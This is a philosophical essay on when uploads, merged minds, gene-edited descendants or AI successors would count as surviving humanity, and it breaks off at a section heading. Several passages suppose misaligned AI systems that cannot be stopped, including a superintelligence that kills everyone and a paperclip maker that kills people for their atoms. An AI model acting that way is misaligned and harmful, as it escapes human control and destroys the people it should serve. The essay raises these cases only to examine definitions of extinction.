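# When uploaded, merged or heavily modified descendants would count as surviving humanity

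## What a survival guarantee has to decide

A survival guarantee is a lasting commitment that humanity will not go extinct or be replaced. Whether a society has kept it depends on what counts as humanity. For most of history that needed no discussion, since the only candidates were people. Copying brains into computers, linking minds together or redesigning the human genome would change that. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020) ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of human minds kept running. Such an emulation, or upload, is a mind that runs on a computer and copies the working of a particular human brain.

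Critch and Krueger were thinking of two books. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described people replacing themselves with digital emulations of their own minds, and in 2016 the economist Robin Hanson described an economy in which human-like emulations, modified and selected for their jobs, do most of the work. Critch and Krueger left their question open because they suspected that the answer would make little difference to most current work on keeping humanity alive alongside AI, though it might matter later. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but their definition of misalignment still depends on the answer. They count an AI system that humanity cannot stop as misaligned if it brings about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Suppose such a system made the air unbreathable and kept eight billion contented uploads running underground. Whether it was misaligned would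 depend on whether the uploads belong to "the human species".

Weak forms of a survival guarantee already exist. In the *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997), UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, proclaimed that present generations should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind. A tribunal applying that sentence to a planet of uploads would first have to define "humankind". Forecasters have faced the same problem on a small scale. In *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, jzima (2017) asked users of the prediction site Metaculus to estimate the probability of extinction. By October 2025, about 1,800 forecasters had taken part and the forecast stood at 1%. The question's rules don't count AI systems or emulations as humans, so a world populated only by thriving uploads would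 be recorded as an extinction.

### Rival definitions of humanity

The simplest definition of human extinction is based on species. *Human extinction*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise counts humanity as extinct when no living member of the species remains. By this test, humanity is not extinct if a catastrophe kills billions but leaves anyone alive, or if people can no longer reproduce but some are still living. As Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’*, scientists use the same test to declare any species extinct, such as the dodo, and it makes the date of extinction easy to determine.

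In a 2013 paper on existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's long-term future, the philosopher Nick Bostrom deliberately dropped the species test and defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes his reason, which is that nothing suggests the biological concept of a species matches what people have reason to value. In his view, if humans evolved or modified themselves until they could no longer interbreed with people of today, that need not be a catastrophe in any sense.

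Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, bases a similar position on moral agency. In *The Precipice* (2020), he explains that he speaks of humanity because humans are the only known beings who respond to moral reasons and argument. He adds that his word "humanity" should also cover any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

Bostrom and Ord would usually agree about uploads, but they differ over origins. Convergence Analysis discusses a possibility that Bostrom raised in 2009, in which humans die out and another intelligent species later evolves on Earth. That species would be intelligent life that originated on Earth, but humans would not have given rise to it, and Bostrom wrote that its fate would not strictly be part of the future of humanity. Ord's phrase "give rise to" excludes such a species, as does Convergence Analysis's reference to humanity or its "descendants".

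The philosopher Torres (2025) gives a harsher example in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, in which an AI system far more capable than people kills everyone and continues to exist. If the system is intelligent life from Earth, Bostrom's wording implies that humanity has survived. Torres also gives a minimal definition, under which human extinction has occurred if there were tokens of the type "humanity" at some time T1 and there are none at a later time T2. People can accept this definition and still disagree about every hard case, because it doesn't specify what counts as humanity.

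Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, use "human" to mean *Homo sapiens* and any descendants, biological or not, of at least comparable moral status. On their definition, the killer AI would count only if it qualified as a descendant and had moral status at least comparable to a person's.

| Definition of humanity | Only uploads remain | An unrelated species evolves after humans die out | An AI kills everyone and carries on |
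|---|---|---|---|
| Living members of *Homo sapiens* | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Bostrom's wording | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Ord | Survives if uploads are moral agents | Extinct | Survives if the AI is a moral agent |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Survives if uploads are descendants of comparable moral status | Extinct | Survives if the AI is a descendant of comparable moral status |

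Bostrom and Ord were writing about risk and wanted a word for whatever it would be a catastrophe to lose, so they defined it by what is valuable. This is a sensible way to decide what to protect but an awkward way to check whether a survival guarantee has been kept, because it will tend to count humanity as having survived whenever things have turned out well.

The species test also has a gap, which Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. They treat the end of *Homo sapiens* as an existential loss because they assume that humanity's prospects would end with it. They note that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would need to define continuity and revise the classification. (A successor is any being that exists after humans because of what humans did, whether or not it counts as human.) The species test lacks a continuity criterion, which is a test for deciding whether the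 existence of later beings means that humanity has survived.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, observes that two people can both oppose human extinction and want opposite things. One wants to preserve the species, while the other is indifferent to its fate or would even like a "superior" species to replace it. Both could sign the same survival guarantee if it doesn't define what counts as surviving humanity.

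### Terminal, final and normative extinction

Clearer terms for what might be lost remove some of the confusion. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) distinguishes three kinds of extinction. The article is a polemic against transhumanists and longtermists, whom Torres accuses of caring little whether *Homo sapiens* survives, but the distinctions are useful even if the accusation is unfair.

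Terminal extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, with or without successors. In Torres's example, genetic engineering produces a new species within a generation or two, and the remaining *Homo sapiens* then die out.

Final extinction is the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* without any successor. For example, a pandemic would cause final extinction if it killed everyone and no engineered species or thinking machine remained.

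Normative extinction is the loss of whatever made humanity worth preserving. By Torres's definition, it happens when humanity's successors lack something they ought to have. Torres gives the example of an AI system built to make paperclips, which kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies and then makes only paperclips. The idea also applies to cases where humans remain. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would live on, but without complex language, art or science.

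Preventing just one of the three kinds of extinction would not be a satisfactory guarantee. A promise to prevent terminal extinction would still allow posthumans to keep the last humans in pens or as pets, a future Torres mentions. A promise to prevent only final extinction would be nearly worthless, because the paperclip maker is itself a successor and would satisfy the promise by existing. Normative extinction comes closest to what most people fear, but a promise to prevent it requires prior agreement on what made humanity worth preserving, which is most of what is in dispute.

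### Survival, moral status and value

Talk of worth also makes it easy to confuse three questions: whether the successors have moral status, meaning that others owe them consideration for their own sake; whether it is good that they exist; and whether they count as surviving humanity. A survival guarantee depends only on the third.

Beings can matter morally without counting as surviving humanity. Visitors from another planet might have full moral status, but nobody would conclude that humanity had survived in them. In a 2017 paper that Finneron-Burns discusses, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that if artificial creatures would live significantly better lives than people do, humans should engineer their own extinction and leave the resources to those creatures. Shiller thinks the replacement would be an improvement, but he calls it extinction all the same. A reader who accepted his whole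 argument would still have to conclude that the society had broken its guarantee.

Humanity could survive in a bad state. Finneron-Burns describes a world in which every human leads a wretched life, perhaps after a climate catastrophe or under a totalitarian world government, and suspects that most people would deny that humanity had survived there. This seems doubtful, because the misery has to be happening to someone, and the natural answer is humanity. But her discussion contains a distinction the problem requires, between features that are constitutive of humanity and features that are value-giving. If flourishing is constitutive, humanity ends when flourishing does, whereas if it is only value-giving, humanity continues but loses its worth. Her own definition, which requires human bodies, reason, culture and flourishing, treats flourishing as constitutive. Anyone who proposes a continuity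 criterion needs to argue that the feature it picks out is also constitutive, since showing that a feature is precious does not show that humanity ends without it.

Whether humanity survives a transition is also a separate question from how the transition happens. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short, and nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely chose to have no children. Critch and Krueger likewise allow that humanity could go extinct by choice, in a habitat that stays survivable to the end. Consent matters a great deal to whether anyone did wrong, but much less to whether humanity still exists afterwards. Humanity could end even if everyone gladly moved into computers, and it could survive a forced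 move, though the force would be a terrible injustice.

### False acceptance and false refusal

A continuity criterion can be wrong in two ways. It can count humanity as having survived when it did not (false acceptance), or as having ended when it survived in a new form (false refusal).

Torres describes a world whose inhabitants run experiments, write poetry, drink in bars and cheer for their sports teams exactly as people do now, but have no conscious experience. If humanity's survival requires conscious experience, a tribunal that looked only at behavior would wrongly accept these inhabitants as surviving humanity. The species test can make the same kind of error. Finneron-Burns cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Johann Frick in which humans continue as separate generations, each starting from scratch with no knowledge of any earlier one. The species survives, but Frick holds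 that much of what people mean by "humanity" does not.

A false refusal would occur if people survived uploading but a court following the species test declared all eight billion of them dead. If society instead applied its criterion in advance, as a condition for permitting a change, the error would block something that would have kept humanity going, perhaps in a better state. Torres quotes Ord's fear that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander its legacy, and Bostrom's view that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

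Under an ordinary regulation, false acceptance is plainly worse than mistaken refusal, because no one can reverse it once the last human brain is gone, whereas a society that refuses a change now can permit it later. But a survival guarantee is meant to last, and a mistaken refusal written into it could last as long as the guarantee does.

### Four cases

A criterion is best tested for both errors on cases fixed beforehand. Very small populations would make those cases harder to judge. Finneron-Burns asks whether humanity has survived if one man and one woman are left, just able to feed themselves and reproduce but not to rebuild the population. Geneticists' estimates of the smallest population with enough diversity to persist don't settle the matter either, because they range from 150 to 40,000 people, according to Torres. The four cases that follow have large, self-sustaining populations,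 so the verdict doesn't depend on numbers. No one in them is still human in the ordinary sense, with an unaltered body and a separate mind.

*Uploads.* In this scenario, technicians scan every living person's brain, destroying it in the process, and computers run the copies. The copying meets the standard Bostrom set in 2002, so each upload keeps the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Later the uploads create new digital minds that aren't copied from any human brain. The new minds could eventually far outnumber the uploads, and a criterion that counts the uploads as surviving humanity may exclude the new minds.

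Suppose engineers merge people's minds in groups of 10,000, until each group thinks as one. A world population of eight billion becomes 800,000 minds. The bodies stay alive and biologically ordinary, and their children also join groups. By the species test, humanity has not gone extinct, even though no one thinks individually any more.

*Heavily modified descendants.* Parents edit their children's genes, and the children pass on those edits and add others. This continues for 40 generations, or 1,000 to 1,200 years at 25 to 30 years a generation. The last generation could not have children with people of today, and they feel and reason differently. They still descend from people of today through an unbroken line of parents and children.

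In the comparison case, *Homo sapiens* dwindles until no one is left, and AI systems trained on human culture remain, building and maintaining further systems like themselves. No human gave birth to any of them and none is a copy of a human brain, yet they may have more information about human history and literature than any person ever had. This case tests the reasons for accepting the other three as survival. For instance, someone who accepts the uploads because they carry on human science and art must either accept these systems for the same reason or give another reason to exclude them.

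### Five criteria

Philosophers, biologists and others have proposed tests of several kinds, and each of the following takes a different feature to be what makes later beings humanity:

- Biological descent: later beings are humanity if an unbroken line of reproduction connects them to the humans of today, or, in a stricter version, if they also still belong to the same species.
- Psychological continuity: later beings are humanity if an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and other mental links joins them to people who lived before the change, which is the test that some theories of personal identity apply to a single life.
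- Gradual change: later beings are humanity if the path from present-day people to them consists of small steps, with no sudden break at which one kind of being gave way to another.
- Recognizable human values: later beings are humanity if they care about enough of what humans care about for people of today to recognize the concerns as their own.
- Self-identification: later beings are humanity if they regard themselves as humanity and take its past to be their own.

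## Biological descent and membership of the species

"Biological lineage" can mean belonging to *Homo sapiens* or descending from it. Over a few generations the two coincide, because children belong to their parents' species, but over long periods descendants can become a different species. The ancient fish species from which all land vertebrates descend is extinct, although its descendants include every living bird, lizard and person. A survival guarantee based on membership would require later beings to still be *Homo sapiens*, while one based on descent would require only an unbroken line of parents and children, whatever the children had become.

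Biologists already use a pure descent test for groups larger than species. *Biological species* explains that systematists now recognize only groups that consist of a common ancestor and all its descendants. The traditional group "fish" fails this test because it leaves out the land vertebrates, which also descend from the last common ancestor of all fish. However much a lineage changes, it stays in any group that passes this test. If "humanity" were the name of such a group, everything born of humans would belong to it, even a distant descendant as small and simple as a shrew, and humanity would end only when the last descendant died.

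### What makes an organism a member

Membership is harder to determine because biologists disagree about what a species is. The biologist Richard Mayden counted 22 definitions in 1997, and the philosopher John Wilkins counted 28 in 2018. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, the bioethicist Rueda (2022) finds that most definitions share three elements: the potential to interbreed, similarity of the genome, and genealogy. People alive today meet all three, but redesigned people might meet only some.

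The interbreeding account defines a species as a group of organisms that can mate and produce fertile offspring. This has a clear biological rationale, since exchanging genes helps keep the members of a population similar, and without that exchange two populations can diverge. But the account excludes every organism that reproduces asexually, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* points out that most reproduction on Earth is asexual. If future people reproduced only by cloning, they would belong to no species on this account, even if each had the same genome as someone living now.

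Genetic similarity would handle the clones better. Rueda cites UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome, which treats the genome as the basis of the fundamental unity of all members of the human family. It is hard to say, though, which similarities count and how much is enough. A defining trait would have to be present in every member for as long as the species lasted, and absent from everything else that ever lived. But mutation can remove a trait from any newborn, related species inherit many of the same genes, and unrelated species can evolve the same trait separately, as primates and pandas did with opposable thumbs.

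The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser version, in which a species is a cluster of traits that tend to occur together because of mechanisms such as interbreeding or a shared way of developing. An organism can lack some of the traits and still belong to the species, as a three-legged dog does. But members of one species can also differ in these mechanisms, and the usual reason for assigning the different mechanisms to one species is that the organisms share a lineage. An account based on similarity therefore still relies on ancestry to determine where a species begins and ends.

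In *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), the philosopher David Hull went further and argued that a species is a historical individual, like a single animal, rather than a kind, like gold. Anything with the right atomic structure is gold, wherever and whenever it exists, but the parts of an animal have to be connected to one another. Species evolve by natural selection, which can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on. Because this requires a causal link between generations, Hull concluded that a species must be continuous in space and time, and that the organisms in it are its parts.

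On this view, a human being need not have any particular trait. A child born without the capacity for reason, morality or social life is fully human because the child is part of the lineage, whereas a perfect human double that evolved on another planet would not be human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the double to a boy's best friend who looks exactly like him but is not a member of his family.

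Hull's view changes what it would mean for humanity to survive. Torres's minimal definition, on which humanity exists as long as there are tokens of the type "humanity", treats humanity as a kind. If humanity is an individual, asking whether it has survived is more like asking whether the oak in the garden is the tree someone planted in 1900. The oak looks nothing like the sapling, but it is the same tree if it has been growing there all along.

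Some philosophers reject the conclusion. Philip Kitcher takes species to be sets of organisms, and allows some of those sets to be defined by structural similarity alone. The usual reply is that taxonomists don't call such groups species. Males and tree-nesting animals, for example, are real biological kinds, but each includes members of many species. A set restricted to one lineage would also exclude the double from another planet, as Hull's view that species are individuals does, so a survival guarantee could be written without settling whether species are sets or individuals.

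### Ending without dying out

Hull explains what holds a species together, but a court would also need to know when a species has ended. The dodo ended when the last dodo died, but a species can also end in name while its lineage continues. Palaeontologists sometimes find one form gradually changing into another through successive layers of rock, with no sign that the lineage split. If the earliest and latest forms differ enough, they name them as separate species. In this case, which palaeontologists call pseudoextinction, the older species has a date of disappearance although no population died out on that date.

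It can be hard to tell from fossils whether this has happened. For years many researchers thought that *Australopithecus anamensis*, an early relative of humans, had simply turned into *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the famous skeleton Lucy. A skull described in 2019 suggested the two had lived at the same time, which would mean the lineage had split.

The entomologist Willi Hennig, who founded the modern method of classifying by ancestry, avoided pseudoextinction by adopting the convention that a species lasts from one splitting of its lineage to the next, however much it changes in between. *Homo sapiens* could then survive any amount of redesign, provided everyone was redesigned together. But the convention also ends the parent species at each split. If a colony on Mars permanently stopped exchanging genes with Earth, *Homo sapiens* would cease to exist even if the people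 on Earth had not changed. That makes the convention a poor basis for a guarantee of human survival.

The biologist Kevin de Queiroz tried to reconcile the rival definitions by treating a species as any separately evolving lineage of populations. He counts reproductive barriers and the other definitions' criteria only as evidence that lineages have separated. His definition would also tend to count an unsplit lineage as one species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that de Queiroz gives no independent rule for when one lineage has become several, so biologists have to use the rival definitions to decide.

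In Torres's terms, the pseudoextinction of *Homo sapiens* would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, since successors would remain. It would also be hard to notice, because people would not be dying in unusual numbers and every parent would recognize their own child.

### How far genetic engineering has got

Natural selection would probably take a very long time to turn humans into something else. Rueda argues that genetic enhancement could speed this up. Tools such as CRISPR-Cas9 let scientists delete, replace or insert DNA. Changes to an embryo, egg or sperm can pass to later generations, so edits can accumulate. The human genome could change a great deal, especially if engineers inserted genes from other animals to give people new physical abilities. Eventually, enhanced and unenhanced people might be unable to have viable children together. The two populations could then no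 longer exchange genes, and Rueda treats this as the point at which they diverge.

Current embryo editing is nowhere near producing heavily modified descendants. The first babies known to have come from edited embryos, whom the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018, had changes aimed at a single gene. In 2026 the geneticist Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University released a study of base editing, which changes individual letters of DNA, in human embryos. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, the researchers called clinical use premature. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer who wasn't involved in the study, noted that the embryos didn't carry a disease-causing mutation for the editing to fix.

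In April, Undark (2026) nevertheless named three startups that had considered using embryo editing in pregnancies, though one of them, Manhattan Genomics, had closed in March. Its co-founder Cathy Tie now runs Origin Genomics. In September, Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin was testing its technology for repairing disease-causing genes. Making a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, and KQED, a public broadcaster in California, reported that another of the three startups, Preventive, was looking at other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates.

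Much of the profession wants to delay heritable genome editing. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeats a call by three cell and gene therapy organizations for a ten-year moratorium. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) also argues for waiting at least ten years, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026), written after the Columbia study, calls for a temporary moratorium.

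Repairing a disease gene would usually give a child a sequence that most people already have, which makes the child's genome more typical of the species. A new species would require different kinds of edits, made on a large scale for many generations. Undark also quotes a prediction that historians will see one recent meeting about the technology as the moment when humans took control of their own evolution, which is a large claim for attempts to repair disease genes.

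### Forty generations of editing

In the case of the heavily modified descendants, the changes take place over 40 generations. To see what the interbreeding account implies, we can assume that two people can have children together if they are no more than 15 generations apart. Most of these couples could never meet, but the assumption could be tested with frozen eggs and sperm.

Suppose people today, generation 0, could have children with generation 10, and generation 10 could have children with generation 20, but generations 0 and 20 were too far apart to have children together. If being able to interbreed made two generations the same species, 0 and 10 would be the same species, and so would 10 and 20. Two generations that are each the same species as a third must be the same species as each other, so 0 and 20 would be the same species too. Yet the interbreeding account puts them in different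 species because they cannot interbreed.

No generation is the first non-human one. Generation 23, for example, can't be the first, because its members could have children with anyone in generation 22 or generation 8. The same problem arises for every other candidate.

A court could avoid this problem by making generation 0 the standard, since the promise was made to them. Generations 0 to 15 would then count as human, and the guarantee would fail with generation 16, about 400 to 480 years from now. This gives a definite rule, but the result depends on which generation is chosen as the standard. If it were generation 5, generation 20 would still count as human. If every generation renewed the promise with itself as the standard, nobody would ever see it broken, but generation 40 would differ from people today as much as if no promise had been made.

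Alternatively, the court could accept any generation connected to generation 0 by a chain of compatible generations. All 40 would pass. But a similar chain runs from people today back through their ape ancestors towards the first vertebrates, so the rule would make those ancestors human too. If the court applied the rule only to future generations, it would in effect be testing for descent instead of species membership.

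Living animals can show the same pattern in space. In a ring species, neighboring populations can mate with each other, but the populations at the two ends of the ring cannot. Biologists can treat the whole ring as one species because genes can still pass between the ends through the populations in between. Generations 0 and 40 can't exchange genes this way, because genes pass only from earlier generations to later ones.

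The membership test may still be useful, since many good concepts have vague boundaries. Some men are bald, for example, even though no particular hair marks the start of baldness. With generation 0 as the standard, generation 5 is clearly human and generation 40 clearly isn't. Generations 16 to 24 could not have children with either end of the series, which is roughly what one would expect of a long transition. But if the guarantee is to prevent the change, someone will eventually have to tell a couple that they are not allowed to have the child they are planning. The interbreeding account gives no good reason to stop this couple rather than their parents or their children.

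### Kinship and the case for descent

Descent doesn't have this problem with the 40 generations, since each has parents in the one before. But descent may not deserve any weight. Some opponents of handing the world to AI systems argue that it does, by comparing humanity to a family. Parents don't love their children for their intelligence or kindness, they argue, and would refuse to exchange them for cleverer, kinder and happier strangers. People may reasonably feel the same about their own kind. Some who hold this view would accept even great changes, provided each generation endorsed the next.

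This argument doesn't need human bodies to have special value in the universe. A mother who prefers her own son doesn't think everyone else should prefer him. Finneron-Burns makes a similar point with a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or machines do science and write music, but it can matter to humans that humans do.

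Finneron-Burns uses the kinship people feel with their own kind to argue that humanity must have human bodies. That kinship seems to me a better reason to require descent than to require membership of *Homo sapiens*.

A woman who learned that her distant descendants could not have children with anyone of her generation would have no reason to think of them as less her own.

Kinship bears on what humanity is, as well as on what people care about. A family survives as long as it has living descendants, even if its founders would have found them strange. If humanity is something like a very large family, descent is part of what it means for humanity to survive.

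One objection to the comparison is that a preference isn't justified merely because it is natural. People also have inborn urges to hurt their rivals, and most try to resist them. Another objection is that an adopted daughter belongs to her family without descending from anyone in it, and someone might propose adopting AI systems in the same way. The defender of kinship can answer that adoption adds to a family, and that few parents would adopt a child on condition that their other children die without heirs.

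The remaining difficulty is how distant these descendants are. The family tree of someone born 40 generations from now has 2^40 places for ancestors from today's generation. That is about 1.1 trillion, more than 130 times the number of people now alive, so the same ancestors must appear many times. A person today who cares about that future generation can hardly be caring about an identifiable branch of their family, so the feeling has to extend to humanity's descendants in general. It may well do so, but it is then weaker and more abstract than love for a grandchild.

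### What the species concept leaves out

On membership, the case of the 40 generations supports Bostrom's objection that the concept of a species doesn't track what people have reason to value. If the line between species falls between generations 15 and 16, nothing that anyone values has to change at that point. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, likewise holds that evolving into a distinct species would not in itself be cause for concern.

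Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would agree, and adds that a species that evolved from *Homo sapiens* would probably have even greater capacities. The second claim is doubtful because natural selection favors whatever leaves more offspring, and Finneron-Burns herself mentions Bostrom's scenario in which humans evolve to be extremely numerous and unintelligent.

Bostrom's objection shows that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a loss, but not that humanity would still exist afterwards. The objection is stronger against the reason for making the promise, because a society would have little motive to guarantee the survival of a category no one cares about.

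Kinship is one possible motive for valuing descent, and it leads to a basic disagreement about impartiality. Greaves writes that, under certain conditions, the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by AI need not be a catastrophe "from the impartial point of view". A person who values descent can accept this and reply that the promise was never impartial, because people made it on behalf of their own descendants.

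Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys the ability to reason. This is a harder case for descent as a criterion, because people go on having children who are *Homo sapiens* by every definition. She suggests that the same loss could happen without a virus, if people lost their intelligence by depending on technology. She concludes that humanity would have ended, because the abilities that set humans apart are part of what people want to preserve.

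She may be wrong about when humanity ends. Suppose the virus disappeared after 300 years and the next children born could reason again. Most people would probably say that humanity had recovered from a disaster, not that a second humanity had appeared. That makes sense only if something had survived in the meantime, and the lineage is the obvious candidate. If the virus never disappeared, and the descendants were still living like other apes five million years later, it would seem much less apt to say that humanity had survived. Descent may be enough for humanity to survive an interruption, but a guarantee of survival that required only descent would be satisfied by a future that almost nobody would want.

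### Are AI systems descendants?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AI systems are literally descendants of humanity. He uses the word as general Darwinian theory does, where a thing's descendants are later things that resemble it, that it causes to exist, and that tend to produce similar things in turn. Inheritance through DNA is a special case of this. Hanson argues that human evolution has been mostly cultural for hundreds of thousands of years, and that people who pick up someone's habits are that person's cultural descendants. In his account, advanced AI systems are inheriting nearly everything in human culture that they can.

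Hanson counts a novel as a descendant of its author. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, their motions are technically that person's descendants too, although of little value because they share few features with the person and soon stop. He therefore considers descendants more worth indulging if they inherit more features, need more support, do less harm to other descendants and are more likely to reproduce widely.

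One reader objected that "descendant" comes from evolutionary biology, where it means biological offspring, and that few biologists would accept the wider use. That is mostly a dispute about a word. The same reader made a better objection, that people's concern for their biological descendants doesn't transfer to AI systems just because one word can cover both. Another reader argued that people become attached to particular human beings, and to humanity for its shared traits, but seldom care about descendants merely because they are descendants.

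The ranking is a problem for a survival guarantee because, if pebbles and novels are descendants, being a descendant can't be enough for humanity to have survived. An AI system would differ from a novel in how much it has inherited and how well it can carry on by itself. Those may be good reasons to care about it, but they concern similarity and independence, so anyone convinced by them would no longer be relying on descent.

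In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher Roden (2013) widens the idea of descent more carefully, because he doesn't assume that a descendant of humans is human. He begins with the Wide Human, the planet-wide network of people and the languages, institutions, machines and domestic animals that they depend on and that depend on them. Anything that relies on this network to function and contributes to it is a "wide human", including a mobile phone or a toothbrush. Members of *Homo sapiens* are also "narrowly human".

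An entity is a wide descendant if a technically mediated process produced it and either a part of the network or an earlier wide descendant caused that process. Edited children, uploads and AI systems can all qualify. A wide descendant is posthuman if technical alteration has taken it out of the network, so that it can function and reproduce independently, or if it descends from something that left in that way. Roden calls this the disconnection thesis.

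Roden contrasts disconnection with a proposal by the bioethicist Nicholas Agar, who would call enhanced people posthuman only if they could no longer interbreed with the mainstream population. Roden objects that biotechnology could move genes between groups that can't interbreed, and that the test can't be applied to beings that don't reproduce sexually. Disconnection covers a much wider range of cases. For example, people whose brains shared thoughts directly, without sentences, might become unable to take part in human society, and outsiders unable to take part in theirs, even if the two groups could still have children together.

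Both tests work best when an altered group separates from an unaltered one, but in the hard cases for a survival guarantee, everybody changes. The 40 generations never leave the network, because it changes with them, and no unmodified population exists alongside them that they might be unable to join. They therefore seem to remain wide humans throughout. But if the network counts as human only while members of *Homo sapiens* are running it, they became posthuman at some point. Which reading is right depends on whether a society of modified descendants is still a human society, which the test was supposed to decide.

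The AI systems in the comparison case raise the same problem. They build and maintain their successors without people, which looks like a clear case of disconnection, but someone could argue that they inherited the network from the last humans and never left it. Roden's thesis helps detect a separation while it is happening, but it is much less useful for deciding whether what remains after a complete replacement is still humanity.

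The criterion is also hard to apply in advance. Roden thinks that nobody can reliably predict what a disconnection will be like until the technology for it exists, and perhaps not until it has happened. He concludes that people who want to evaluate posthumans have an interest in creating them or becoming them. A society that has promised not to be replaced would risk breaking that promise if it did either.

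### Verdicts on the cases

The heavily modified descendants pass the test of biological descent in every generation. They fail the membership test if it requires that they can interbreed with people today, but pass it under Hennig's convention, provided the lineage never split. To exclude them, a court would have to rely on the species concept and choose a standard generation to locate the boundary. The descent test gives the more defensible answer here, although it would give the same answer if the edits had removed the descendants' ability to reason. The merged groups, whose members still have ordinary bodies and children, pass both tests.

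The AI systems in the comparison case meet neither criterion, because they have no human parents and belong to no biological species, however much human history they contain. They count as descendants only in Hanson's or Roden's wider sense, and descent in either sense is not enough to show that humanity has survived.

Uploads are not members of *Homo sapiens* on the interbreeding or genetic accounts, because they have no bodies to breed with and no genomes to compare. Hull's argument is slightly easier to extend to uploads, because the hereditary links it requires need not be genetic. Uploads that copied themselves with variations could form an evolving lineage, though it would be a strange continuation of a biological one.

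Whether uploads pass the descent test depends on whether a person can survive being copied, so that question has to be settled first. If the scan killed a woman and produced a new being that resembles her, the new being has no mother, and the line of parents and children ended with the last person scanned. If the woman survived and now runs on a computer, she is still her mother's daughter, and the line includes her. Even then, the digital minds that uploads later design would fall outside the line, unless designing a mind counts as having a child.

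## Psychological continuity

People who want to upload themselves usually expect to wake up inside the computer, not just to leave a copy behind. The theory that best supports this expectation is that a person survives as long as their mental life continues in the right way, whatever happens to the body.

In the seventeenth century, John Locke suggested that memory makes someone the same person over time. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) objects that, on this view, no one could forget anything they had done. A man who couldn't remember putting on his shirt this morning would not be the person who put it on.

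Parfit's version includes other links besides memory, such as the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out, or between the earlier and later times at which someone has a belief or desire. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links like these. It is strong if the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so no single link has to last.

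The theory uses chains of psychological connections because direct connections fade over time. Suppose a woman has 5,000 direct connections to herself yesterday, and each day one in a thousand of those remaining lapses while new ones form. After 20 years, only about three of the original 5,000 would be left. She would have almost no direct connection to her younger self, but she would still be psychologically continuous with her because each day in between would be strongly connected to the next. Being the same person, like being the same species, must be transitive (if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C), so the theory relies on continuity, which is transitive, rather than strong connectedness, which is not.

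Parfit then defines what it is to be the same person. X today is the same person as Y at some past time if and only if:

- X is psychologically continuous with Y;
- this continuity has the right kind of cause; and
- it has not branched, as it would if two later people were both continuous with Y.

He adds that being the same person consists only in these facts, and that there is no soul whose location could settle a doubtful case.

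Whether a person survives uploading depends heavily on what counts as the right kind of cause. The narrow version of the theory requires the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain, so nobody would survive a scan that destroyed it. Wider versions accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all. Parfit thinks the choice between these versions matters little. He compares it to the case of a blind man whose artificial eye gives him experiences that match whatever is in front of him. People could argue about whether the man really sees, but what he has would be just as good as sight.

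### The view that people are animals

Animalists reject the psychological continuity view. They hold that each of us is numerically identical to an organism, meaning that the person and the organism are one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike without being numerically identical, because they are still two balls. On this view, a patient on life support who will never think again still exists, but a person whose body is destroyed during scanning does not, however well the upload remembers being that person.

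The usual argument for animalism starts with the human animal in the chair where a philosopher is sitting. The animal has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If the philosopher were anything other than that animal, the chair would contain two thinkers.

Thought experiments support both psychological and bodily accounts of survival. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, notes that many people think they would go with their brain if surgeons moved it to another body, which suggests that they identify with their minds and not with the whole animal. Bernard Williams imagined a case that favors the body. In Parfit's retelling, a surgeon tells a prisoner that he will soon suffer terrible pain, during which the surgeon will erase his memories, give him Napoleon's, and finally give him Napoleon's character. Hardly anyone in the prisoner's place would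 be relieved by the planned changes. He would expect to feel the pain to the end, even though nothing of his own psychology would be left.

A court that relied on intuition could therefore reach either verdict on an upload, depending on which story it heard.

### BioDave and DigiDave

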